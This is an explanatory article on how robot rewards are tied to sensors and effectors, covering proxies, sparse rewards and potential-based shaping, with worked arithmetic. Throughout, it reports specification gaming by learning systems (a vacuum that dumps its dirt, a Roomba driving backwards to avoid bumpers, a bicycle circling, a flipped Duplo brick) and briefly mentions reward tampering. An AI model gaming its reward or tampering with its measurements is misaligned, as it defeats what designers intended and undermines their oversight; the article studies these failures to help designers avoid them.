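# Rewards tied to a robot's sensors and moving parts, and why they are hard to specify

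## What a reward is and which parts of a robot it can be tied to

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn the highest total of a numerical score, called the reward. Roboticists use it to teach machines to walk, grasp and assemble things because they can score the results and let a learning algorithm find the movements, instead of writing down the correct movement for every situation. On a physical robot, the score must come from something measurable, such as the angle of a joint, a contact switch, the height of an object or a camera image. The robot learns whatever raises that score, which is often the intended task, but robots have also earned excellent scores with behaviour their designers never wanted.

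Robots have sensors, which measure things (a joint encoder gives the angle of a joint), and effectors, which act on the world, such as wheels, legs, grippers and fingers. A coupled reward depends on the readings, positions or commands of particular sensors or effectors.

### States, actions and returns

The standard vocabulary comes from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). It divides the world into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step t, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and uses it to select an action, Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. In the book's example of an arm that picks up objects and puts them down, the actions are voltages sent to the joint motors, the states are the latest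 joint angles and velocities, and the reward is +1 for each object placed, less a small amount for jerky motion. The reward function is the rule that turns a state and an action into a reward. The policy is the learned rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

The agent learns to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counted for less:

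Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones. With γ = 0.9, a robot that receives +1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Small choices in this sum change what a robot learns. Sutton and Barto pose a puzzle about a robot that gets +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discounting, and doesn't improve however long it trains. It doesn't learn to escape faster because an escape after ten steps and one after a thousand both return 1. With γ = 0.9, an escape on step 10 returns 0.39 and one on step 50 about 0.006, so faster escapes get a higher return. A reward of −1 for every step spent inside the maze also favors faster escapes.

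A robot seldom has access to the full state. Its sensors provide an observation, which may leave out information the task depends on. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must find a toy in a cluttered room with only a camera on its wrist. The toy's location is part of the state, but the robot observes only what the camera shows. A designer can compute the reward from a measurement that the policy never receives, and much of robot learning relies on this.

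### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment inside the robot's body rather than at its outer surface. They usually count a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware as part of the environment, because anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. The reward is presumably computed inside the robot's body too, but they treat it as external because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The line marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge, so an agent may know exactly how its reward function works.

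The word "arbitrarily" matters when the reward depends on the robot's own parts. A policy cannot write a number into a joint encoder, but it can use the motor to turn the joint and so bring the encoder to nearly any value in its range. That is harmless if the joint angle is the task, but risky if the angle stands in for something out in the room, because the robot can then change the measurement without changing the room. The textbook's boundary is also a modelling convention that hardware does not enforce. The camera, the wiring and the computer that runs the reward program are physical objects too, and a robot able to interfere with them could raise its reward that way, which researchers call reward tampering.

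### What a reward can measure

The quantity closest to the policy is the action it commands, which the control program already has without a sensor. *PvP* (2025), a method for training humanoid robots, uses a reward with thirteen main terms for walking at a requested speed, one of which penalises abrupt changes between consecutive commands. Such a term discourages jerky motion that could damage a gearbox, but it depends only on the commands, so the same commands score the same whether the motor is working or stalled. Comparing the command with the joint's actual movement provides some of the missing information. *Blind Dexterity* (2026), which trains humanoids to handle objects without vision or force sensors, relies on how outside contact changes the relationship between command and movement, and describes the resulting signal as a noisy and spatially coarse stand-in for the load on the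 joints.

A reward can also be tied to joint and effector readings, which for some tasks measure the goal itself. *BricksRL* (2024), a platform for reinforcement learning with Lego robots, includes an arm with four motors that must match a randomly chosen set of motor angles within 100 steps, so the motor encoders directly measure success. In *PvP* the joint terms are secondary. Matching the requested horizontal speed earns up to 1.0, while the sum of squared joint torques has a weight of −0.0000004, so a sum of 100,000 would subtract only 0.04. The balance matters because a robot rewarded only for keeping its torques and joint speeds low would do best by lying limp on the floor.

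Joint readings also give little information about what the joint is touching. A gripper that stops before it is fully closed is probably holding something, but it may have jammed. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (Ibarz et al., 2021) describes a grasping project that dealt with this by combining the gripper's encoder values with a comparison of camera images taken with and without the grasped object.

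Contact sensors detect touch directly, even when the hand hides it from cameras. *TaRL* (2026) learns rewards from demonstrations recorded with touch sensors. These rewards are robust to changes in the object's position, because a firm grasp gives the same reading wherever on the table the object stands. For the same reason, the reading does not show whether the object is in the right place, and adding a visual reward improved the results further. A force reading also does not identify what the finger is pressing on. In *DexEngine* (2026), which turns recordings of human hands into training data for robot hands, the fingertip force supplied to the policy is the sum of all contacts, not just contact with the object. A reward computed from that number alone would be as high for pressing on the table as for gripping the cup. Distance sensors have a similar weakness, because they detect that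 something is near but not what it is.

Many tasks involve an object, and the obvious quantity to tie the reward to is the object's position. Given the positions of a cup and a shelf, a program can compute the distance between them at every step. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, contrasts object distance, which can be computed from positions, with cleanliness, which "requires other evidence". Even position can be hard to obtain. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which one robot arm, covered with a cloth, held an object rigidly while a second arm learned to manipulate it, so the position of the first arm's gripper gave the object's position. This method fails for deformable objects, granular material and food, which have no single position.

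A camera covers far more of the scene, but a program has to turn its pixels into a score. In *VE2VF* (2026), which trains real robots on tasks with a lot of contact, a classifier takes the robot's state, including camera images, and outputs done or not done. The robot receives a positive reward only for done. Images do not show how hard a gripper squeezes or anything hidden behind the arm. They can also change when the task does not, which can distort a reward computed from them. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, found that the ceiling lights in their laboratory had been switching off automatically for part of the night, which left them with very dark images.

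People can judge things that no instrument on the robot measures, such as whether a kitchen looks tidy. But a person cannot judge thousands of steps an hour, so designers usually collect a limited number of judgements and use them to train a reward model, whose score serves as the reward. In PEBBLE, a method in the *Physical AI* survey, people choose which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer, and a graded reward is learned from their choices. The robot then optimises the model's estimate of people's judgement, and Ibarz and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit a learned reward even while new judgements are still coming in.

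In practice, designers combine these sources so that one covers what another misses. *OmniTacTune* (2026), which trains physical robots on tasks such as plugging in a charger, first rewards the arm for approaching the object, then for moving the object along a planned path. Further terms use touch sensors to reward stable contact and penalise unsafe contact. If the safety penalty triggers, the robot receives a large negative reward and starts again. Each added term needs its own weight, and a badly chosen weight can let one term outweigh the rest.

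### What a simulator supplies

Most of these measurement problems disappear in simulation. The simulator has to store the position, speed and contacts of every body to compute the next instant, and a reward function can read them directly. A reward computed from the full and correct state of the task is called a ground-truth reward. The policy in *DexEngine* also reads contact forces and the object's friction, mass and bounciness from the simulator, which a real hand would need instruments or separate tests to measure. *WARL* (2026), a training method for legged robots, explicitly separates information a real robot can obtain (posture, velocity and contact) from information only the simulator provides (the robot's position error and the shape of the terrain).

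Outside simulation, someone has to buy and install any instruments the robot lacks. Ibarz and colleagues mention a motion sensor that measured the angles of a door and its handle while a robot learned to open the door, and a motion-capture system that measured a four-legged robot's walking speed. Such equipment confines the learning to the laboratory. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue that a robot meant to keep learning in ordinary surroundings must get everything it needs for learning, including the reward, from its own sensors.

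A common compromise is to use the extra information only during training. *Blind Dexterity* gives the object's true position and velocity to the critic, the part of the learning program that estimates future return, but not to the policy that runs on the robot. Hu and colleagues do something similar on physical robots with additional sensors, and report better results than earlier methods on eight manipulation tasks. The policy can then work without the instruments, but it cannot keep learning from a reward that depends on them. For example, a robot whose reward came from the simulator cannot compute that reward in a customer's kitchen.

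### Proxies, sparse rewards and shaping

The reward a designer can compute is therefore seldom exactly the one they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward, which captures the designer's real aim, from the proxy reward, which the designer writes down and the robot optimises. According to the paper, bad proxies survive because designers test them in the situations that come to mind, where they work. In its grid-world example, a robot learns to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thought of lava, so the proxy has no penalty for it, and in a world with lava the robot drives straight through it.

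Another test in the paper used two simulated sensors that agreed throughout training about which squares were targets. In the test world, some squares looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and a robot that followed the written reward exactly drove to them. The paper's remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about the designer's aim, work out which other rewards would have produced the same behaviour in training, and plan cautiously where those rewards disagree. In the grid world, a robot using this method avoided the lava and went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

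One way to keep a proxy close to the aim is to reward only the finished task. Such a reward is sparse, and sparse rewards make learning slow, because a robot that moves at random may never plug in a charger even once and so has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way, such as moving the plug nearer to the socket. (Sutton and Barto use "shaping" differently, in the psychologist B. F. Skinner's sense of changing the reward as the learner improves.) Sutton and Barto are wary of rewarding subgoals, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. They would rather leave the reward alone and give the learner a good initial estimate of how promising each state is. *VE2VF* adds that shaping rewards take time to design and do not carry over to the next task. One form of shaping, based on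 differences in a "potential" assigned to each state, leaves the best policy unchanged.

Rewarding only the result can also prevent learning. Sutton and Barto recount a study by Reddy and colleagues in which a simulated glider learned to climb on rising air. The glider did not learn when the reward was the height gained over a whole flight, with a large penalty for touching the ground. It learned best with a reward every second that combined the vertical speed and acceleration of the wind around it. With this proxy for height gained, crashes fell nearly to zero, and the trained glider spiralled upwards inside the column of air.

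Researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a robot satisfies a proxy without doing the intended task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish this from the lava case, where the robot reaches its target but does harm on the way, which they call a negative side effect.

### The vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust

A well-known example of reward hacking is a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned in a footnote that an agent judged by the amount of dirt it cleans up might bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up again. In the 2010 edition, the agent cleans the floor, dumps the dirt back on it and starts over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite that edition for a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust in order to collect more. Russell and Norvig were describing a performance measure, the outside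 standard for judging an agent, rather than a reward used in training, but an agent could exploit either in the same way.

Suppose a room has ten squares with one gram of dust on each, and the robot works for 60 minutes. In one minute it can clean one square, or empty its bin and spread the dust back over the whole floor. An honest robot cleans for ten minutes and then stands still. A dumping robot cleans for ten minutes, empties the bin in the eleventh and repeats, so it completes five rounds and cleans five more squares. The table gives their undiscounted totals under two rewards.

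| Reward | Honest robot | Dumping robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per gram collected | 10 | 55 |
| 1 point per clean square at the end of each minute | 555 | 290 |

The dumper's 55 is the most any behaviour can earn under the first reward, so a learner that finds the best policy will dump. Discounting does not change this, because the two robots earn the same for the first ten minutes and after that only the dumper earns anything. A designer might subtract a point for each gram ejected, which would reduce the dumper's total to 5, below the other robot's 10. This would not fix the 1995 version, in which the extra dirt comes from outside and has never been in the bin.

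Rewarding the clean floor, as Russell and Norvig recommend, removes both tricks, but a clean floor is harder to measure. They acknowledge in a footnote that weighing the dirt is easier than determining how clean the floor is. Weighing takes one cheap sensor, a scale in the bin, while the clean-floor reward needs a reading from every square in every minute. They also insist that the measure should concern the state of the environment and not the agent's own opinion of it, since otherwise an agent could succeed by deluding itself. A robot that has to compute its reward from its own camera cannot fully meet that condition. If the vacuum cleaner received a point each minute for every square on which its camera detected no dirt, it could face the wall for the whole hour and collect 600 points.

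## Rewards from movement and contact sensors

Small wheeled robots usually carry a few cheap sensors that detect lines on the floor, bumps or wheel rotation. A designer can turn these readings into a reward with a little code, but each reading covers only a small part of the robot's situation. Several well-known cases of specification gaming come from such robots, and a theorem from 1999 shows how to avoid one common cause.

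### A Lego robot that avoided the bend

Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether Lego's programmable robot kits were suitable for teaching the subject. The learning algorithm, Sarsa, ran on board a physical robot. In one task the robot had to follow a marked track. It could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on the track. The robot learned to alternate left and right turns, which carried it slowly backwards in a zigzag, and it went over the straight stretch at the start again and again. Vamplew had expected it to drive forward and follow the bends.

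The robot had no reverse action, but a combination of turns can move a robot backwards. Suppose that it turns by running one wheel backwards while the other stands still, using the left wheel to turn left and the right wheel to turn right. If the wheels are 10 cm apart, a 10-degree turn moves one wheel back by about 1.7 cm. A left turn followed by an equal right turn then leaves the robot facing its original direction, with both wheels about 1.7 cm further back.

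The reward gave the robot no reason to do anything but shuffle on the straight. If each step on the track earns 1 point and γ = 0.9, shuffling there forever has a return of 10, and so does following the whole path perfectly. A robot that reaches a bend after five steps and has a one-in-five chance of losing the track there for good has an average return of only 8.8. Sarsa probably made the bend look even worse, because it estimates the return of the robot's actual behaviour, including random exploratory moves, which do more harm on a bend than on a straight.

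A reward for progress along the path would have separated the two behaviours, but the robot's sensing was too limited to measure it. Mindstorms robots usually follow a line with a light sensor pointed at the floor, which can distinguish the line from the floor but gives the same reading everywhere along the line. Vamplew therefore dropped the position-based reward as infeasible and added a reward for choosing the forward action.

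The forward bonus makes shuffling less rewarding, because the turns that carry the robot backwards earn no bonus. But the bonus can be too large. If one step in four on the path has to be a turn and the bonus is more than four times the on-track reward, the robot would get more reward by driving straight off the track and continuing forward. Like any reward based only on commands, the bonus does not depend on whether the robot is moving.

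Vamplew was describing his own physical robot, so the evidence is good, though it comes from a small teaching project. Lego robots have since gained much more computing power, and *BricksRL* links them by Bluetooth to a computer with a graphics processor. But even with a better learning algorithm, Vamplew's original reward would still not favor taking the bend.

### A Roomba with no rear bumper

The evidence for the next case is much weaker because it comes only from a hobbyist's Twitter post, which gives no reward weights, training time or measurements. The hobbyist, who posts as Custard Smingleigh, described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, so that it would learn to get around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hits on the bumper sensors. According to the post, "It learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers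 on the back." *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, quotes the post and credits a Tumblr blog for finding it.

The explanation is still plausible. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per metre travelled in either direction and loses 5 points each time its front bumper is pressed. If it drives forward and hits something every 10 metres, it earns 5 points per 10 metres. In reverse it earns close to 10 points over the same distance, because a rear collision only delays it. A robot that had learned to steer around furniture would also earn 10, but reversing earns nearly as much without any steering skill.

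Adding a rear bumper would fix the blind spot directly. Counting only forward speed is cheaper, but it discourages the robot from backing out of a corner when it should. A robot in open space can also still earn reward by driving forward in circles without touching anything. The undated hobby project log *Problem and Setup* describes a robot that steered ten times a second using one camera and a record of its past actions, while a separate controller held its speed constant. The robot first learned to drive in tight circles, which its builder considered a correct answer to the problem as stated. The builder then added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot was driving straight.

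### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a simulated bicycle to stay upright and then to ride to a goal. One neural network kept the balance and another steered towards a target 1000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They pointed out that the reward function rewarded this, and that circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle.

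To see how much a circle can earn, let the reward be 1 point for every metre by which the bicycle gets closer to the goal, and nothing when it gets further away. On a circle of radius 30 metres, the points nearest to and furthest from a distant goal differ by the diameter, 60 metres. The bicycle therefore earns 60 points on one half of each lap, loses none on the other half, and is back where it began. A direct ride earns 1000 points and ends. Circling overtakes it on the seventeenth lap, after a little over three kilometres, and can go on earning forever. (A bicycle circling the goal itself, which is how the story reads in *Specification Gaming Examples*, would stay at a constant distance and earn nothing.)

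If distant rewards are heavily discounted, however, the best policy under the faulty reward may well have been to ride to the goal. A lap is 188 metres long, so circling earns about 0.32 points per metre, against 1 point per metre for riding straight at the goal. With heavy discounting, the direct ride is therefore worth roughly three times as much. The bicycle could still have settled into circles, because a learner that can barely balance will find a stable circle long before it finds a straight line to the target. The one-way reward then gives it steady credit for circling and never a penalty that would push it out of the circle.

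The line follower and the bicycle both ended up repeating a cycle that returned them to where they had been. Their designers wanted progress, but the line follower's reward did not measure it, and the bicycle's reward counted movement in only one direction. The Roomba instead drove backwards, which kept its collisions out of the reward.

### Why designers add rewards for progress

The simplest way to stop a robot from collecting reward by going in circles is to give no reward for progress. Smart and Kaelbling did this in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, using a physical robot that detected walls and obstacles with a laser range-finder. In their obstacle-avoidance task, the robot got 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The run ended when the robot reached the goal or hit an obstacle, so it earned nothing by circling.

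Sparse rewards make learning slow. Smart and Kaelbling simulated a robot steering at random down a 10-metre corridor, with the only reward at the far end. Even at the best setting, the robot took slightly over two hours to get there once. They therefore began by driving the real robot with a joystick or a simple hand-written controller while the learning program observed. With that help, all the training on the physical robot took about two hours. In corridor following, the learned policy performed about as well as the best that one of the researchers could do with the joystick.

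They also considered a denser reward, such as the sum of the distances to the obstacles divided by the distance to the goal, but noted that dense rewards are much harder to construct. Their example is flawed because a robot parked 10 cm short of the goal, with one obstacle 3 metres away, would earn 30 points for every step it stayed there, while reaching the goal would end the run.

### Potential-based shaping

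Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. When the robot takes action a and moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward R plus a shaping reward:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, Φ can be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting (γ = 1), riding from 1000 metres away to 999 earns −999 + 1000 = 1 point, and riding back loses 1 point.

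The undiscounted sum around any closed loop is zero, because the potential of each state enters once with a plus sign, when the robot arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. For a loop through states A, B and C:

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

The table compares the undiscounted points for the bicycle under the two rewards.

| Behaviour | Points for getting closer, no penalty for leaving | Potential-based points |
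|---|---|---|
| Direct ride to a goal 1000 m away | 1000 | 1000 |
| One lap of radius 30 m | 60 | 0 |
| 100 laps of radius 30 m | 6000 | 0 |

A large reward for reaching the goal does not solve the problem. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an undiscounted example in which every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns an extra 3. One step forward and one step back then earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 point, so a robot that moves back and forth for long enough will earn more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. If the backward step also loses an extra 3 points, the round trip loses 2 points, the same as without shaping.

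The cancellation still works with discounting. Over a run of T steps from a starting state S₀ to a final state S_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(S_T) − Φ(S₀). As the run gets longer, the first term approaches zero (provided the potentials are bounded), leaving every policy with the same −Φ(S₀). The cancellation depends on the factor γ in the formula. If a designer leaves it out while the learner discounts at 0.99, a step towards the goal earns 1 point, the step back loses only 0.99 after discounting, and the robot again gains a little reward from the loop.

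The full proof uses Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting in the best possible way afterwards. Klassen sets it out in these steps:

1. By definition, Q* satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it: Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]. Here E is the average over what may happen next, and the maximum is over the next action a′.
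2. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. This gives Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].
3. The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. So Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for a robot whose reward is R + F, and must be that robot's own Q*.
4. Within any one state, Φ(s) is the same for every action. Subtracting it lowers all the actions equally, so the best action stays the best.

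The same subtraction applies to every policy, so a nearly best policy under the shaped reward is also nearly best under the original. Without discounting, the proof also requires that every run eventually reaches a final state with no further reward, and that this state has a potential of zero.

Because the potential is zero when a run ends, a bicycle that tips over when it is 900 metres from the goal gets a shaping reward of 0 − (−900) = 900 points for that last step. This brings its total shaping reward to 1000, the same as for a successful ride, so a designer who removes the bonus as an apparent mistake loses the guarantee. The penalty for a fall has to come from the ordinary reward.

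Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without the potential-based form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to such rewards. One of their examples is a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) reports that the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly.

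Suppose each touch earns 1 point and γ = 0.99. A robot that touches the ball on every second step has a return of about 50, so it would ignore a goal worth 10 points. If the reward instead comes from a potential Φ that is 1 while the robot is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, making contact earns 0.99 points. Breaking contact one step later loses 1 point, or 0.99 after discounting. The two cancel, so repeatedly making and breaking contact earns nothing overall.

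No choice of potential changes the best policy, but a good potential makes that policy much easier to find. The ideal potential is the best return attainable from each state, which a designer can only estimate. Klassen describes a grid-world test in which the robot loses 1 point per step and each move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise goes in a random direction. The estimated potential is minus the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8, so a robot 10 squares away starts with a potential of −12.5. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. For a learner that stores its estimates in a table, potential-based shaping therefore has the same effect as following Sutton and Barto's advice to leave the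 reward unchanged and supply good initial estimates.

### When the ordinary reward is wrong

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the ordinary reward, even if that policy is bad. Shaping would not have stopped the Roomba reversing, because reversing already scored as well as careful driving and the shaping adds the same amount to both. For Vamplew's line follower, shuffling and following the path were equally good under the original reward, so the repair had to change which policy was best, which potential-based shaping cannot do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes an extension in which the potential depends on the action as well as the state. A designer could use it to favour the forward action early in learning, but it would not make following the path worth more than shuffling.

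Mistakes in the ordinary reward seem common. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple sanity checks and applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They found flaws in nearly all of the functions and suspect that rewards for other tasks are no better.

Missing measurements are a separate problem. If no sensor registers a collision at the back of the robot, neither the reward nor the potential can depend on it. Smart and Kaelbling's penalty for hitting an obstacle was useful only because their robot could detect obstacles.

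Much can depend on how a designer combines just two measurements, as a more recent example shows. In *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for Nvidia's robot simulator Isaac Sim, a small wheeled robot called Jetbot learns to drive in a commanded direction. Its reward uses only its forward speed and its alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between its heading and the commanded direction. On a physical robot, wheel encoders and a compass could give rough estimates of both.

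Adding forward speed and alignment allows the robot to do well on one and neglect the other. Driving at 1 metre per second at right angles to the command earns 1 + 0 = 1 point per step, the same as standing still while facing the right way (0 + 1). The tutorial's next version multiplies them, so the robot needs both. The Isaac Sim developers liken addition to a logical "or" and multiplication to a logical "and". The Jetbots trained faster with the product, but they learned to drive in reverse whenever the command pointed behind them, because forward speed and alignment are then both negative and their product is positive.

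The developers call this a degenerate solution but add that it may be desirable. For a robot that cannot slide sideways, the product equals its speed in the commanded direction, so reversing is correct if only the direction of travel matters. However, a robot whose only camera or bumper is at the front should not travel in reverse. Replacing the alignment c with (1 + c)/2, which is never negative, would prevent reversing from ever earning a positive reward. A robot commanded to move in the direction behind it would then have to turn round first.

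## A reward tied to one point on a block

Unlike wheeled robots, which are usually rewarded for where they go, robot arms are usually rewarded for what happens to an object. Even in a simulator, which supplies the object's exact position, the designer has to choose which point on the object to measure and what to conclude from that point's height or distance. In 2017 a team at the AI laboratory DeepMind described three ways its own choices had gone wrong.

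### The stacking task

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The simulation closely matched a real arm in their laboratory, with six joints in the arm and three in the fingers. At every step the policy set the speed of all nine joints. Each episode lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps of 50 milliseconds.

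The policy received the angle and speed of each joint, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distances from the bricks to the gripper's pinch point, roughly where the fingertips would meet if the gripper closed. The other readings are enough to calculate those distances, but without the distances the arm needed two to three times as much experience. For each version of the experiment, the team trained 10 agents whose neural networks started from different random values.

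The simplest reward was 1 for every step on which the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. Similar all-or-nothing rewards were enough to teach the arm each half of the task separately, lifting a brick off the table and stacking a brick already in its gripper. The arm never learned the whole task this way because the reward was too sparse.

### A reward in stages

Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for the steps on the way. The table gives what the arm could earn at each time step.

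| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Pinch point inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick stacked on the second | 1.0 |
| Pinch point getting closer to the first brick | 0 rising to 0.125 |
| Raised brick getting closer to its place on the second | 0.25 rising to 0.5 |

The arm earned the reward for the most advanced stage it had reached, not the sum of all of them. The last two rows are smooth terms, which change gradually with distance. For a raised brick at distance d from its place, the reward was

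0.25 + 0.25 × (1 − tanh²(w·d))

where w is a constant that sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The function tanh is 0 at zero and approaches 1 for large values, so the reward is close to 0.5 when the brick is almost in place and close to 0.25 when it is far away. Where w·d = 1, it is about 0.36.

The program tested the 3 cm condition using only the brick's height, without checking the gripper. According to the paper, a brick at that height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick", so the program treated a raised brick as a held one. This is a sensible shortcut, because a height is a single number and a grasp is hard to define, but it depends on where on the brick the program measures the height.

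### The flipped brick

In one of the three failures, the arm flipped the brick instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues explain that the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. They do not say which point, but later accounts such as *Specification Gaming Examples* place it on the bottom face.

The mistake is easy to see with a common Duplo brick, which is about 6.4 cm long, 3.2 cm wide and 1.9 cm tall. The table gives the heights of three possible reference points, not counting the studs.

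| Position of the brick | Middle of the bottom face | Centre of the brick | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right way up on the table | 0 cm | 1.0 cm | 0 cm |
| Upside down on the table | 1.9 cm | 1.0 cm | 0 cm |
| Standing on its short end | 3.2 cm | 3.2 cm | 0 cm |
| Held level, 3.5 cm up | 3.5 cm | 4.5 cm | 3.5 cm |

When the point is on the bottom face, the arm can pass the 3 cm test by tipping the brick onto its end without gripping it. This earns 0.25 a step, as much as a proper grasp. The arm can also earn part of the next 0.25, because the program now counts the brick as raised and adds reward when it is near the other brick. Measuring from the centre would not help with a brick of this shape. Measuring from the lowest point is safer, because that point stays at zero however the brick lies on the table, but it can still rise without a grasp if the brick is propped on the other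 one.

### An arm that held on to the brick

In another failure, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to grasp the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. Neither reward depended on how the fingers held the brick, so a grip with the fingers wrapped under it, where the second brick has to fit, would have earned the same 0.25 as a useful grip.

In the remaining failure, the arm grasped the brick but did not stack it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it started to receive the stacking reward. The paper does not explain this gap, but the 3 cm threshold is one plausible cause. A brick resting on a 1.9 cm brick has its bottom face 1.9 cm above the table and its centre at about 2.9 cm, so lowering it into place could end the grasping reward before the stacking reward begins. Having to open the fingers could have had a similar effect, although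 the published test for stacking checks only the brick's position, not whether the arm has let go.

To see how much a short gap can matter, suppose that 50 steps remain and the arm already holds the brick. If it keeps holding, it earns 0.25 × 50 = 12.5. If it tries to stack, it earns nothing for 5 steps, then 1.0 a step for the remaining 45 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the probability of success is p, trying to stack earns 45p on average without discounting, which is better than holding only if p is greater than 12.5/45, or about 0.28.

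The smooth term makes the problem worse. An arm that holds the brick close to its place earns nearly 0.5 a step, or nearly 25 over the 50 steps, so p has to be greater than about 0.56. Under the full reward, an arm that fails would usually still earn 0.125 a step for having its gripper near the brick. If it earns this during the gap and after a failure, the two thresholds for p fall to about 0.16 and 0.48.

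An untrained arm's chance of stacking a brick is close to zero, so at first it earns more reward by holding on. But then it gets little practice at stacking, and its chance of success stays low. The trained arms in the paper eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. At that success rate, an attempt in the example is worth about 43, compared with 25 for holding.

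Irpan (2018), a robotics researcher, reserves the term "reward hacking" in his essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* for solutions that earn more than the intended one. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt fits this definition, because it earns more than one that cleans as intended, however skilled both are. Irpan considers it much more common for a robot to settle on a poor solution because it has not explored enough. Holding the brick forever and flipping it are poor solutions by this standard rather than hacks, because stacking earns at least twice as much per step as either.

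A designer could close the gap by making the grasping reward last until the stacking reward begins. Raising the stacking reward from 1 point a step to 5 would also help, lowering the threshold in the first example from 0.28 to about 0.06. Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem by rewarding the arm once for lifting the brick instead of for every step it holds it.

### What each version of the reward achieved

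Popov and colleagues compared four versions of the reward, each adding to the one before. They also started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, so that the arm could practise stacking before it had mastered grasping.

| Reward | Both bricks always start on the table | Some episodes start with the brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | No learning | No learning |
| Plus 0.25 for a raised brick | Learned to grasp, very slowly | Some agents solved the full task |
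| Plus 0.125 for reaching the brick | Grasped much sooner but never stacked | Better results |
| Plus the smooth distance terms | Solved the full task | Faster and more reliable learning |

The third row fits the calculation above. The reward for reaching helped the arm find the brick, but nothing then guided the arm from a raised brick to a stacked one. The smooth terms provided that guidance, and the arm learned the full task in fewer than 10 million steps. On 16 real robots working at the same speed, this would take less than 10 hours.

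All of this took a lot of design work for one task, and adding terms can create new problems. Irpan recounts a talk about a simulated hand that was supposed to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The reward measured how far the nail had gone in, and the hand punched the nail in without using the hammer. The researcher then added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand picked the hammer up and threw it at the nail. Irpan heard the story second-hand and had not seen a video.

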